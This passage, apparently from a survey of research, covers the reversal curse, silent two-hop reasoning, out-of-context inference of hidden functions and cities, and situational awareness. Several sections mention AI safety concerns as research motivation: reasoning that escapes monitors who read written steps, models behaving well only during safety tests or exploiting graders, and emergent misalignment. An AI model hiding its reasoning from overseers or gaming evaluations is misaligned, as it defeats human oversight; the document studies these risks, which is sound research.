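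Having one vector per entity is therefore not enough, because training must also be able to change that vector and must store the fact there instead of in weights that serve only one direction. The one-layer transformer in the other proof prevents this in a different way, by giving every pair of input and output tokens an independent score.

Kim et al. (2026), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, report that a network can learn a suitable structure by itself. After training on a dataset of relational facts, their models had bilinear internal representations, in which a relation acts on the vectors of two entities much as $M_r$ does in the scoring rule above. These models also behaved more consistently after an edit to a fact, unlike those that Kevin Meng's group had edited. Kim et al. infer that an edit's success depends on how the model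 represents its knowledge as well as on the editing method.

Two experiments remain hard to reconcile with Wang and Sun's. In one, Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights of a 24-layer network on pairs of single-token entities. The network had a GPT-2 design, which normally uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them. It still did no better than guessing on the directions left out of training. But the pairs were isolated, so the network learned nothing else about either entity in a pair whose reverse was left out.

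That explanation doesn't apply to the miniature world of Coda-Forno and colleagues, where the same relations recur among the same entities and the model still could not reverse the few facts it saw in only one order. Coda-Forno's team concludes that reversal requires training the model to predict the source entity. But Wang and Sun's transformers ranked the right source entity first in most cases without having predicted it from the fact being reversed. The length of training, the proportion of facts stated both ways, and whether the model uses the same vectors for reading and predicting could each explain the difference. A fair comparison would have to vary them one at a time on the same set of facts.

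## Joining two facts without writing out the steps

Wang and Sun argue that a transformer represents an entity one way when it reads the name and another way when it predicts it. If so, other inferences besides reversal should suffer. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", for example, a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. This is a two-hop question, and Lennon, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity. He is the output of the first lookup and the input to the second, so the model would need both representations of him, even though both facts can be used in the order people usually write them.

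A model has little trouble if it can write "The performer is John Lennon" before answering, since it can then read the name like any other word in its context. The task is harder when the model must answer at once. The four-token table shows why training on the separate facts may not be enough. An update on "A then B" raises the score for B in column A, and an update on "B then C" raises the score for C in column B, but neither raises the score for C in column A. The first update even lowers the probability of C after A, from 0.25 to 0.175. Zhu and colleagues also apply their proof about reversal to this case. Unlike the table, a deep network could find B in an early layer and use it to look up C in a later one.

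### Right answers for the wrong reason

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for this route inside pretrained models. Using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", they tested whether the indirect mention of Stevie Wonder made the network recall him internally, and whether the network then used its stored information about his mother. The evidence varied widely between kinds of question.

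A correct answer is weak evidence that a model joined two facts, because it could have used a shortcut. Many web pages mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, so a model may have learned to connect the song and the widow directly. It may also guess from part of the question, for instance by naming a common currency when asked for a currency. Yang's team later built a test set without such questions, removing every case where the first entity and the answer might have appeared together in training text. When the bridge entity was a country, the best models joined 80% of the pairs of facts they knew. When it was a year, they joined 5%. One possible reason is that far more sentences have countries as their subject than years, so models are trained on more examples that start from a country.

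### Two invented facts, then one

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided such shortcuts by using invented facts. They were interested in two-hop reasoning partly because people can monitor an AI system by reading the reasoning it writes out, which works better if the system cannot do the same reasoning silently.

They made up 693 chains of three entities. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The names are ordinary words because the team wanted each to be a single token. To teach the models to combine facts, the team trained them on both separate facts from 450 of the chains, along with a two-hop question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered with and without written steps. For the other 243 chains, the team trained the models only on the separate facts, each in 30 wordings, and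 tested them on the two-hop question.

Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts and could usually join them if they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, all four scored no better than chance. For the two open models, the team could also measure the loss on the right answers, which was about the same as the loss on answers shuffled among the questions. This rules out partial learning too weak to raise accuracy above zero. The first version of the paper was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, after the reversal curse.

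The team tried two repairs on Llama. The first addressed the order of the layers. If the network stores Russ's marriage in a later layer than Hay's birthplace, it finds Hay only after passing the layer that holds her birthplace. The researchers therefore trained the marriages into layers 0–12 and the birthplaces into layers 12–24, but accuracy stayed close to chance. They already had reason to doubt this explanation, because if facts fell into layers at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy would be around 50% rather than near chance. The second repair added a penalty that pushed the network to represent the bridge entity internally at the right moment. The network learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

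Llama did answer some two-hop questions correctly without written steps when the two facts about a chain appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence that it joined the facts, because "Russ" comes before "Showing" in such a document, so ordinary next-token training can link them directly. Llama also answered some questions correctly when its prompt contained both facts along with facts about ten other chains.

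The other result led to the paper's new title. Following a design by Jiahai Feng's group at Berkeley, Balesni's team invented only one of the two facts. They fine-tuned Llama on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and asked who created her favourite language. To answer, Llama had to know from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 such small datasets, the models recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. They answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out the steps, so they joined the facts in perhaps a third of the cases where they knew both.

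The researchers call this definitive evidence of silent two-hop reasoning, since no training text could have linked Hassan-Virtanen to Odersky. That seems right for most of the questions, but in some the invented name itself may hint at the answer. In one of their examples, Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is one of the most common Finnish surnames.

It is still unclear why one real fact makes such a difference. The team's hypothesis is close to Wang and Sun's. Training on the marriage teaches the model to produce "Hay", training on the birthplace teaches it to read "Hay", and the two representations may not match. Scala, by contrast, occurs in thousands of pretraining sentences, in both roles. In online discussion, one of the researchers guessed that a bridge entity may need to take part in many facts, or in other two-hop questions, before a model can use it this way. The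 team had expected a clean failure like the reversal curse, and said they had no good explanation for what they found instead. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao et al., 2025) also reports that models struggle to use fine-tuned knowledge in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar examples.

### One fact, stored in two places

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, trained the 7-billion-weight model OLMo on new facts, then tested whether it could combine them with facts from its earlier training. The new fact could be the first step, as when the model was trained on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and had to name the language spoken in John Doe's city. It could also be the second step. After training on "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", the model had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji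 temple. The model could do both to some extent.

The researchers then repeated the training with some of the 32 layers frozen, so that the new fact could only go into the others.

| Frozen layers | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

*Average rank of the right answer to the two-hop question in the experiments of Feng and colleagues, where 0 means that the model ranked it top.*

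In the first three rows, the model could always recall the new fact, but it could not always use it in a further step. A fact stored only in the last eight layers is retrieved too late for the network to look up anything else, and a fact stored only in the early layers can't be used once the network has worked out the bridge entity. Ordinary fine-tuning stores the fact in both places, because nothing in the training sentence indicates how the model will later need it.

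Two-hop questions resemble reversal in that a model can have a fact in its weights and be unable to use it, because the fact is stored for one role and the question needs it in another. The roles are input and output in reversal, and use in early and late layers in two-hop questions.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, estimated what the extra storage costs. They trained small transformers from scratch on two-hop questions about up to 250,000 invented people, each with 17 relations to other people, such as "boss" or "best friend". Let $N$ be the number of people and $R$ the number of relations. Naming one person out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so a model needs about

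- $N R \log_2 N$ bits to store every fact once and use the same store for both steps;
- $2 N R \log_2 N$ bits to store every fact twice, early and late;
- $N R^2 \log_2 N$ bits to memorise the answer to every two-hop question separately.

With 1,000 people and 17 relations, storing every fact once takes roughly 170,000 bits, storing every fact twice takes 340,000, and memorizing the answer to every two-step question takes 2.9 million. An earlier estimate put the capacity of a fully trained transformer at about 2 bits per weight, so the number of weights a model needs to learn the questions suggests which method it uses. Models that had to answer immediately best fitted the formula for storing the facts twice. Models that could write out the bridge entity, which links the two facts, came close to needing only one copy, since they could start the next step from the first layer of the network.

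The measurement is rough. On one-hop questions, the team found a capacity of 1.6 bits per weight instead of 2, and it calls the support for its hypothesis far from conclusive. But the models' mistakes also support the hypothesis. A model could answer a new two-hop question if both halves had appeared in its training data, each in the same position in some other two-hop question, but it failed if either half had appeared only as a separate fact.

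Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, explain this failure for the second step. In an eight-layer network, they found that the lower layers alone recall a separate fact. The network already represents the answer by the fifth layer, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look the fact up, which they must do when it is the second step of a chain.

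If so, letting the network use its lower layers twice should help. The team gave the bottom four layers and the top four the same weights, so the network ran through one set of layers twice. A fact learned once was then available at both steps, and the network could answer the kinds of two-hop question that the ordinary version never learned to answer. This is a good test of the storage explanation because the researchers did not change which facts the network saw. As far as is publicly known, current commercial models do not share weights between layers in this way.

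The alternative to such a change is to train on the two-hop questions themselves, which seems to help only with the people covered in that training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, gave 100,000 invented people a friend and an enemy each and pretrained GPT-2 models on their biographies. The models could recall 97% of the single facts but correctly answered only about 1% of questions such as when someone's friend was born. The team then added text, in nine formats, that joined two facts about some of the people. In the best case, accuracy on new questions about those people rose to 76%. For people who appeared only in ordinary biographies, it never rose above 2%.

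Of the nine formats, those that left out the bridge entity helped on their own, but those that named it did not. When a sentence names the friend, the model can read the name from the context and gets no practice finding it internally.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models on chains of two, three and four steps. The models could learn all three, but the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly.

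### Real facts and newer models

All this suggests that silent two-hop reasoning should be rare, and in the models of 2023 it was. Around the turn of 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models on facts they had learned in pretraining. One two-hop question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so the answer is radon). One three-hop question required adding 1900 to Michael Faraday's age at death (75), identifying the man who won the Oscar for best actor for a film released in the resulting year (Jack Nicholson), and giving his birth year (1937).

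| Model | Two hops (%) | Three hops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

*Accuracy without written reasoning in Greenblatt's test.*

The design makes memorisation unlikely, because few web pages would connect Faraday's age with an Oscar winner. Greenblatt also chose question types with so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He left out phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. To check that the facts themselves were not the difficulty, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 each step separately, and it got 99.7% right. With written reasoning, it got 96.8% of the full questions right.

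Greenblatt got these scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro by writing the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but the network computes at every token, and the extra tokens seem to let it do more computation before it answers. Without them, Gemini's scores fell to 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4's fell to 17% and 5%.

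The Gemini result is also open to doubt because Google does not let users switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply, counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back with it, and allowed at most 20 tokens. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the score. The model did badly on four-hop questions, where hidden reasoning should have helped most, which supports his estimate.

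His results also settled a bet from January 2023, when Leo Gao, another AI researcher, predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing out the steps and proposed two test questions. One asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. The other asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead. With the filler numbers, Gemini got this right 80% of the time, and Opus 4.5 never did. The first question is easier because the model can look up both numbers at the same time, whereas in the second it needs the sum before it can look up the element.

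*ImplicitHop* (October 2026) confirmed that models can join short chains of facts without writing out the steps, but do much worse on longer ones. It tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off, on chains of Wikidata facts that the models knew individually. They answered 37–64% of two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% once the chain had four steps. When the researchers put the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 other chains, all three models got at least 94% right on chains of up to three steps. At six steps, Kimi got 29% and the others did no better than chance.

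Models learn late to join facts, even when the facts are in the prompt. In November 2026 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, reported on models with 8 billion weights, pretrained on a trillion tokens of public text. Each test gave the birth years of three people, then three other people born in the same years as the first three, and asked when one of the second three was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. The transformers were right about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came with the question. Other network designs did worse.

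### Two steps forward and one step back

None of these scores measures reversal, because a two-hop question needs each fact only in a direction the model can already recall. Greenblatt's questions sometimes go from an element to its atomic number and sometimes from the number to the element, but chemistry texts and periodic tables give plenty of examples of both. A model that had learned each direction separately would do just as well as one that could reverse facts.

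The two failures differ most clearly in how much written reasoning helps. Writing down the bridge entity completely solves a two-hop question, because each step is then an ordinary forward recall. A reverse query has no intermediate step to write down. If a model has learned that Daphne Barrington directed a film and is then asked who directed it, the model can only search through candidate names, as Chaudhry's team trained Gemini to do.

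Scale also seems to help two-hop questions more than reversal. Accuracy on two-hop questions answered without written steps rose from about 10% with GPT-4 to 60% with Gemini 3 Pro, while accuracy on reversing facts that researchers had taught in one order was still near zero in experiments from 2025 and 2026. We would expect this from the gradients. Training on a forward fact changes both early and late layers, so it does at least some of what a two-hop question requires, and a larger model that has seen an entity in many sentences can make more use of those changes. The same update does nothing to teach the reverse link in the simplest models, and almost nothing in the larger ones that researchers have tested.

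The comparison is not entirely fair, because Greenblatt's facts came from pretraining, while the models in the controlled reversal experiments were smaller than Gemini 3 Pro and learned their facts in fine-tuning. On two-hop questions, the same kind of change, from real facts to invented ones, was enough to reduce GPT-4o's accuracy to chance.

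## Inferring a hidden rule, and inferring too much

Models that fail at reverse queries and two-hop questions can sometimes infer a fact that no training document states, from thousands of documents that each give only a small clue. This looks much harder, because a reverse query depends on only one fact stated outright in training, and a two-hop question on two. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning in *Connecting the Dots*. They studied it partly because a developer might try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by deleting every document that states it, but the remaining documents may still imply it.

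### Functions known only by their outputs

The researchers took 19 simple functions on whole numbers, such as x + 14 or division by 3 rounded down, and gave each a random six-letter name such as "rkadzu". About half of the training examples were short Python programs that applied one function to one number between −99 and 98 and printed the result. The rest did further arithmetic with the functions' outputs. No example defined any of the functions. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the printed number. If "rkadzu" stands for division by 3, the answer for 19 is 6.

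After fine-tuning on 96,000 examples, the model had to answer questions such as "What function does rkadzu compute?" with a line of Python and no written reasoning. The team ran that line on a range of inputs to check it against the hidden function. GPT-3.5 wrote correct definitions for most of the simple functions. It also beat the baseline at finding an input that would produce a given output, and at telling whether a function returned whole numbers, fractions or true-or-false values.

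A model asked about an unknown function might guess a common one like x + 14 and be right by luck. To measure how often this happens, Treutlein and colleagues asked about the other function names and counted how often the model gave the same definition. A model that picked one of the 19 definitions at random would score about 5%. The celebrity experiments used a random name for the same purpose.

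The model was much worse at combining functions. For eight of the functions, including x + 14, the training set also contained programs that applied one function to the result of another, or added to or subtracted from a result. For the other 11, the model had seen only single outputs. On those, it beat the baseline by 6% at applying one function after another and by 20% at adding or subtracting. Applying one function after another is a two-hop problem with both steps learned in fine-tuning, and models do badly on such problems elsewhere too.

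Familiarity with the particular function does not seem to explain the model's successes. In a second experiment, the functions added or subtracted constants of up to about 900, and the model could define and invert even x + 883, which is unlikely to be common in pretraining text.

The failures are harder to explain. GPT-3.5 struggled with functions that both multiply and add, such as 3x + 2. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. It had apparently found the right kind of function but could not state the constant. The researchers suggest that tokenization, the other functions in the training set or noise could be responsible. In online discussion, one of them reported that how well a model computed a function on inputs outside the training range only weakly predicted how well it defined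 the function, with a correlation of about 0.16.

### Why inverting a function is possible

Suppose "rkadzu" is a function that adds 14 to its input. The model was trained to predict 20 from the input 6, but never to predict 6 from 20. If it can answer "rkadzu(n) = 20, what is n?", it seems to have avoided the reversal curse.

Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the curse does not apply here, because a simple function is not an arbitrary link between two new entities, and because the model knows from pretraining how to invert functions. The steps would be as follows:

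1. The question contains the name "rkadzu".
2. Fine-tuning has linked this name to the idea of adding 14, and the model uses that link in the trained direction.
3. The model already knows that subtracting 14 undoes adding 14, and 20 − 14 is 6.

No step requires the model to have stored a link from 20 back to 6. But no rule leads from the title of Daphne Barrington's film to her name, so the model would need to have stored that link.

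The closer equivalent of a reverse query gives the rule and asks for the name. The team did ask which variable stands for a function such as x + 5, and the models did better than the baseline. But the question listed five names, so a model could go from each name to its rule, as Lin's models did with the celebrities on multiple-choice questions. The tests that asked for a hidden city's code or a hidden variable's name also listed the candidates in the prompt. The names were never prediction targets in training, because they appeared in the questions and the loss covered only the answers. Given how models behaved in the celebrity experiments, GPT-3.5 probably could not have produced "rkadzu" from "x + 5" alone.

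### Cities, coins and hidden variables

In another task, the hidden facts were the identities of five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each had a code such as "City 50337", and the training examples gave its distance or compass direction from a known city. One example might give City 50337's distance from Sydney as 16,900 km, which by itself only places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A circle around a second known city crosses the first in at most two places, and a third distance can be used to tell which is correct. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, added random errors of up to 200 km and rounded the results, so a model had to combine many examples to find the location.

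GPT-3.5, trained on about 5,000 examples per city, gave the right name 56% of the time, compared with 20% for naming one of the five at random. It could also use the answer in a further step. When asked to choose a common food in City 50337, with the other four options coming from countries near the right one, it gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. An instruction at the start of every example made the task easier by stating that the codes stood for real cities, so the model only had to work out which ones.

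The coin task tested whether models could combine evidence that is random. Each training example gave the result of one flip, and the model later had to say whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. With $n$ flips, the share of heads typically strays from the true probability $p$ by

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p$ around 0.75 and 122 flips, the standard deviation of the observed fraction is about 0.039. The halfway point between the two candidates is 0.05 from each, or 1.28 standard deviations, so the best possible guesser would be right about 90% of the time. The team calculated that 122 is the smallest number of flips that gives this accuracy.

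All the models leaned towards 80%, whichever coin they had trained on, so their answers were inaccurate. But the models trained on the 80% coin leaned more strongly. The researchers could use the strength of the preference to tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4. The models also exaggerated the bias they had seen, giving heads a probability above 90% for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time.

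In a third task, the model had to infer the hidden values of eight variables, each either 0 or 1. Each training example gave only whether the sum of four to six of them was odd, which on its own reveals nothing about any single variable. After training, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In all the tasks above, the model could attach what it learned to a name, but the last task had no names. Each training document showed three inputs and their outputs for a function drawn at random from a set of two, without indicating that there were two functions or what they were. The model usually failed to pick exactly the right two functions from a list of five, but it did better than the baseline. A name therefore seems to be helpful but not necessary.

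GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the team ran on both models. On three of them, GPT-4 was no better at the training task, so its advantage there came from better inference.

### Better from training than from the prompt

In the celebrity experiments, models did far better with the facts in the prompt than after training on them. Treutlein and colleagues found the opposite. When they put up to 200 training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, it did worse on every task than after fine-tuning, and it did no better than the baselines on the tasks involving cities, coins and hidden variables.

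The comparison favours fine-tuning because the researchers chose tasks they expected fine-tuning to solve, gave the fine-tuned models thousands of examples and did not let the models reason in writing about the examples in the prompt. But increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 200 barely helped, and GPT-4o with examples in its prompt still did worse on the cities than fine-tuned GPT-4.

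The contrast makes sense because reversing a fact in the prompt only requires copying a name from one sentence, while working out a hidden city from 200 distances requires a calculation that the model would have to complete in a single forward pass. Fine-tuning spreads the same calculation over hundreds of updates, each of which moves the model slightly towards the right city. The result also suggests that the fine-tuned models did not answer questions by recalling their training examples and reasoning from them.

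### One vector added to the network

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied what these updates change. They repeated the function and city tasks on Google's Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuning it with LoRA, a common method that keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. These additional weights, called an adapter, add a vector to the network's internal activity at each token, and in principle that vector could differ for every input.

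The team compared the vectors that the adapter added on a training example with those it added on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, and nearly all of them lay along the same line. The fine-tuning had in effect learned a steering vector, a fixed vector that pushes the model's activity in one direction. When the researchers extracted this direction and added it to the original model, the model could state the hidden function, though less reliably than the fine-tuned one.

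They then skipped the adapter and trained a single vector $v$ directly. Wherever the code name occurs in the text, the internal activity $h$ at one chosen layer becomes

$$h + v.$$

Nothing else in the model changes. On the function and city tasks, models with such a vector did as well as or better than the models with adapters.

Wang and colleagues offer what they call a fuzzy hypothesis. The model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, or of adding 14, which other parts of the network use to answer many kinds of questions. Training finds a vector that moves the code name towards this representation. The model can then name the city and suggest a local dish, although no training example asked for either, because it learned to answer such questions about Tokyo in pretraining.

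This account also predicts limits on what the model learns. The vector takes effect only where the code name appears in the text. A question that mentions Tokyo and asks for its code doesn't include the code name, so the vector has no effect until a candidate code appears. If the hypothesis is right, a model can learn that "City 50337" is Tokyo and still be unable to reverse the fact, just as it was with Barrington.

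Several results fit the hypothesis less well. If training moved the code name to one fixed representation of the city, the learned vector should resemble the difference between the model's activity on "London" and its activity on the code for London. The team found almost no resemblance, and training runs with different random seeds produced quite different vectors, which apparently lead to the same answers. The top words associated with the Tokyo vector were meaningless fragments. Adapters trained on all layers at once learned the training tasks but did very poorly on the questions about functions and cities, while an adapter on one well-chosen layer succeeded. The best layer was the second for the function 3x + 2 and the fifteenth for Tokyo. A model can thus contain the right concept but fail to connect to it, depending on which weights training can change.

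### An ability that comes and goes

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the ability to make these inferences repeatedly disappeared and returned during pretraining, although it should improve as pretraining continues if it depends on concepts learned there. They tested OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish checkpoints, the copies saved at intervals during pretraining. They fine-tuned a series of checkpoints on the function and city tasks and asked each to state the function or name the city.

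One test in the study uses only a prompt. The prompt lists subtractions and additions whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, then ends with a sum whose answer breaks the pattern. The largest OLMo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, solved 81% of these final sums after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable over the same period.

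Instability in training doesn't seem to fully explain the swings. When Wen and colleagues trained a checkpoint for one more step, even with a large step size, its answers hardly changed. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. The researchers think general mechanisms and shallow habits compete for a limited number of weights, and that the most recent training data determines which ones prevail. In support of this, when they continued pretraining from one checkpoint on data chosen to favour either the pattern or the arithmetic, the model's behaviour on this test settled in the chosen direction.

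For the fine-tuning tasks, they conjecture that the representations of functions and cities break and recover, but they did not measure these representations. The results from Gemma suggest another possibility, that the concept is present throughout and fine-tuning sometimes fails to reach it. Averaging over four random seeds makes luck in a single run less likely to explain the swings, but it does not show which explanation is right.

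An experiment on one finished model tests only one point in training. GPT-3.5, which failed on x + 5, might have succeeded a few billion tokens earlier. This doubt applies less to the reversal curse, which has appeared in many models of different sizes from several developers.

### Conclusions without support

The same tendency to connect what they learn can also lead models to unjustified conclusions. Huang and colleagues, whose one-layer models could infer people's language from their city, also fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion weights on a similar task that included nonsensical associations.

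The experiment used 100 invented people, divided into five groups of 20. In one version, each group lived in a different city. The training set gave everyone's city but the language of only four people in each group, and the model was tested on the languages of the other 16. If the four people in Paris whose language was given all speak French, the model should guess that Raul, who also lives in Paris, does too.

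In another version, the researchers shuffled the languages, so that people in Paris spoke Mandarin. The remaining versions paired unrelated things. For example, everyone born in Brazil wrote programs in Assembly, a low-level programming language.

| Model | City and its real language | City and a wrong language | Birth country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
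|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

*Average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, where 0 means that the model ranked it top. Each figure is an average of three runs.*

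Five of the ten candidates were the right kind of answer, such as languages, and the other five were cities. A model that had learned only to answer with a language would choose among the five at random and have an average rank of 2. All the models did far better on the real languages. On the arbitrary pairings, 17 of the 20 scores are below 2, so most models had learned to expect that another person born in Brazil would write Assembly. The exceptions are Qwen on two tasks and Mistral on the shuffled languages. The scores are close to best-case figures, since the researchers tried six learning rates and reported the one with the best test score.

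The effect also appeared with real people. The team took 500 names from a set of trivia questions and gave each an arbitrary birthplace and sport, again pairing birthplaces with sports. All five models ranked the expected sport higher than chance among the ten sports, though Llama's results varied greatly between runs.

Huang and colleagues conclude that valid inference and hallucination, a model's habit of stating falsehoods, come from the same mechanism. Their proof for the one-layer model shows why the mechanism makes no distinction. Suppose that in each group, the training set gives both facts for $m_{\text{train}}$ people and only the city for the other $m_{\text{test}}$. If the weights are a product of two matrices, training moves towards a solution in which the expected answer for a test person beats every rival by a margin of at least

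$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\; 1\right\}.$$

Trained answers have a margin of at least 1. With four people whose answers are trained and 16 whose answers are not, the guaranteed margin for the untrained answers is 0.5. With one and 99, it is 0.1, which is still enough for the model to give the expected answer. The formula depends only on the numbers of people, not on what the facts mean, so the guarantee is the same for French in Paris and Assembly in Brazil. If the model learns a single matrix instead, the margin over the other possible implications is zero, and it can only guess.

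The mathematics is the same as for the identity bridge, except that the missing corner of the table is now the language of a person whose city the model has learned.

Whether "hallucination" is the right word for these errors is debatable. In the training data, every person born in Brazil whose programming language was given wrote Assembly. Someone who knew nothing else about these people might reasonably expect the next one to do the same. A sensible person would also know that birthplace has little to do with programming languages, and would want more than four examples. The experiment shows that the models drew the conclusion despite having this background knowledge, but not that the conclusion went against their training data.

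Models can also draw broader conclusions of this kind. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that was trained to give 19th-century names for birds and then behaved in general as if it lived in the 19th century. Another example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

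Evans's group has also described negation neglect, a failure in which models do not learn the negations in their training text. This would be unsurprising if models learn by association, because a sentence that denies a link between two things still mentions both, and strengthening the link is easier than storing the denial.

### Reaching for what is already there

Wang's hypothesis suggests that, in general, a model learns an unstated conclusion when training can reuse a representation that already exists. The city task is direct evidence, because the model's existing knowledge could also lead it to the wrong answer. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London, but not from a small French town. Treutlein and colleagues therefore chose five very famous cities, so the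 56% success rate applies to places that models know unusually well.

The same preference appeared with the languages. The two training sets had the same structure, but the real pairings, which the models knew from pretraining, ranked between 0.00 and 0.13, while the shuffled ones ranked between 0.19 and 4.55.

But the representation does not have to come from pretraining. Pretraining gave no model a reason to link Brazil with Assembly, yet most learned the link during fine-tuning from facts about four people. The model could reuse what it was learning about those four for the new person, who shared their birthplace. The facts about unrelated celebrities have no shared details to reuse, but the connected facts used by Lampinen's group do, which may be why Gemini could reverse some of them.

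The condition is not sufficient. GPT-3.5 surely had a representation of adding 5, yet it could not say that this was what the function did. The all-layer adapters failed on a version of Gemma that succeeded with a single vector. The reasoning also risks being circular, since researchers tend to infer that a representation exists from the model's success. A stricter test would measure how well a model represents each function or city before fine-tuning, use those measurements to predict which ones it will be able to name, and only then fine-tune it. The published checkpoints of OLMo 3 would suit this test because the ability appears and disappears across them while the architecture and the fine-tuning data stay the same.

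## What models infer about themselves

A model that can infer an unstated rule about "rkadzu" might also infer something about itself. Pretraining text includes research papers on how developers train and test language models, and news about particular models. Fine-tuning adds examples of how the model should behave. A model that combined these sources could learn what kind of system it is, how its developers test it and how it tends to behave, even if no training sentence stated these facts.

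Berglund and colleagues came across the reversal curse while studying this possibility. They worried that a model might behave well only during a safety test, and also that a model that recognised the test could exploit its flaws, for instance by giving answers that human graders find convincing instead of true ones. They were mainly interested in inferences that a model makes without writing out steps that overseers could read.

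### Self-locating knowledge

In *Taken out of context*, the team defined a model as situationally aware if it meets three conditions:

- it knows in technical detail, about as well as a human engineer, how developers train, test and deploy models like itself;
- it can recognise which of these stages it is in;
- this knowledge is self-locating, which means that the model connects it to itself.

The idea of self-locating knowledge comes from analytic philosophy, and the team illustrates it with the actor Brad Pitt. Suppose Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt. He now knows some facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is Brad Pitt. If the story says Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that the story may be about him.

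A model could similarly learn from a paper that models of a certain kind pass a certain test by giving a certain answer. If it did not know that it was one of those models, it would not use this fact when it took the test.

In 2023 the team judged that base models such as GPT-3, which are pretrained but not trained as assistants, were weakly aware at best and did not meet the second or third condition. Pretraining teaches a model a lot about language models, but it rewards predicting human documents, not making true statements about the model itself. Assistant training does reward such statements, but it is short, and the team was unsure how much new knowledge models gain from it.

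A later benchmark, the Situational Awareness Dataset from *Me, Myself, and AI*, has more than 13,000 questions. Some test whether a model can recognise text that it wrote, predict its own behaviour or tell an internal evaluation from real use. Evans, who worked on the benchmark, described another task in the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. The prompt gives humans one instruction and AI systems another, such as to answer in German, and the model must follow the one that applies to it. Many models at the time did surprisingly badly on this task. Base models generally did much worse on the benchmark than models with assistant training, and scores rose when the prompt included facts about the model.

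### Seven invented chatbots
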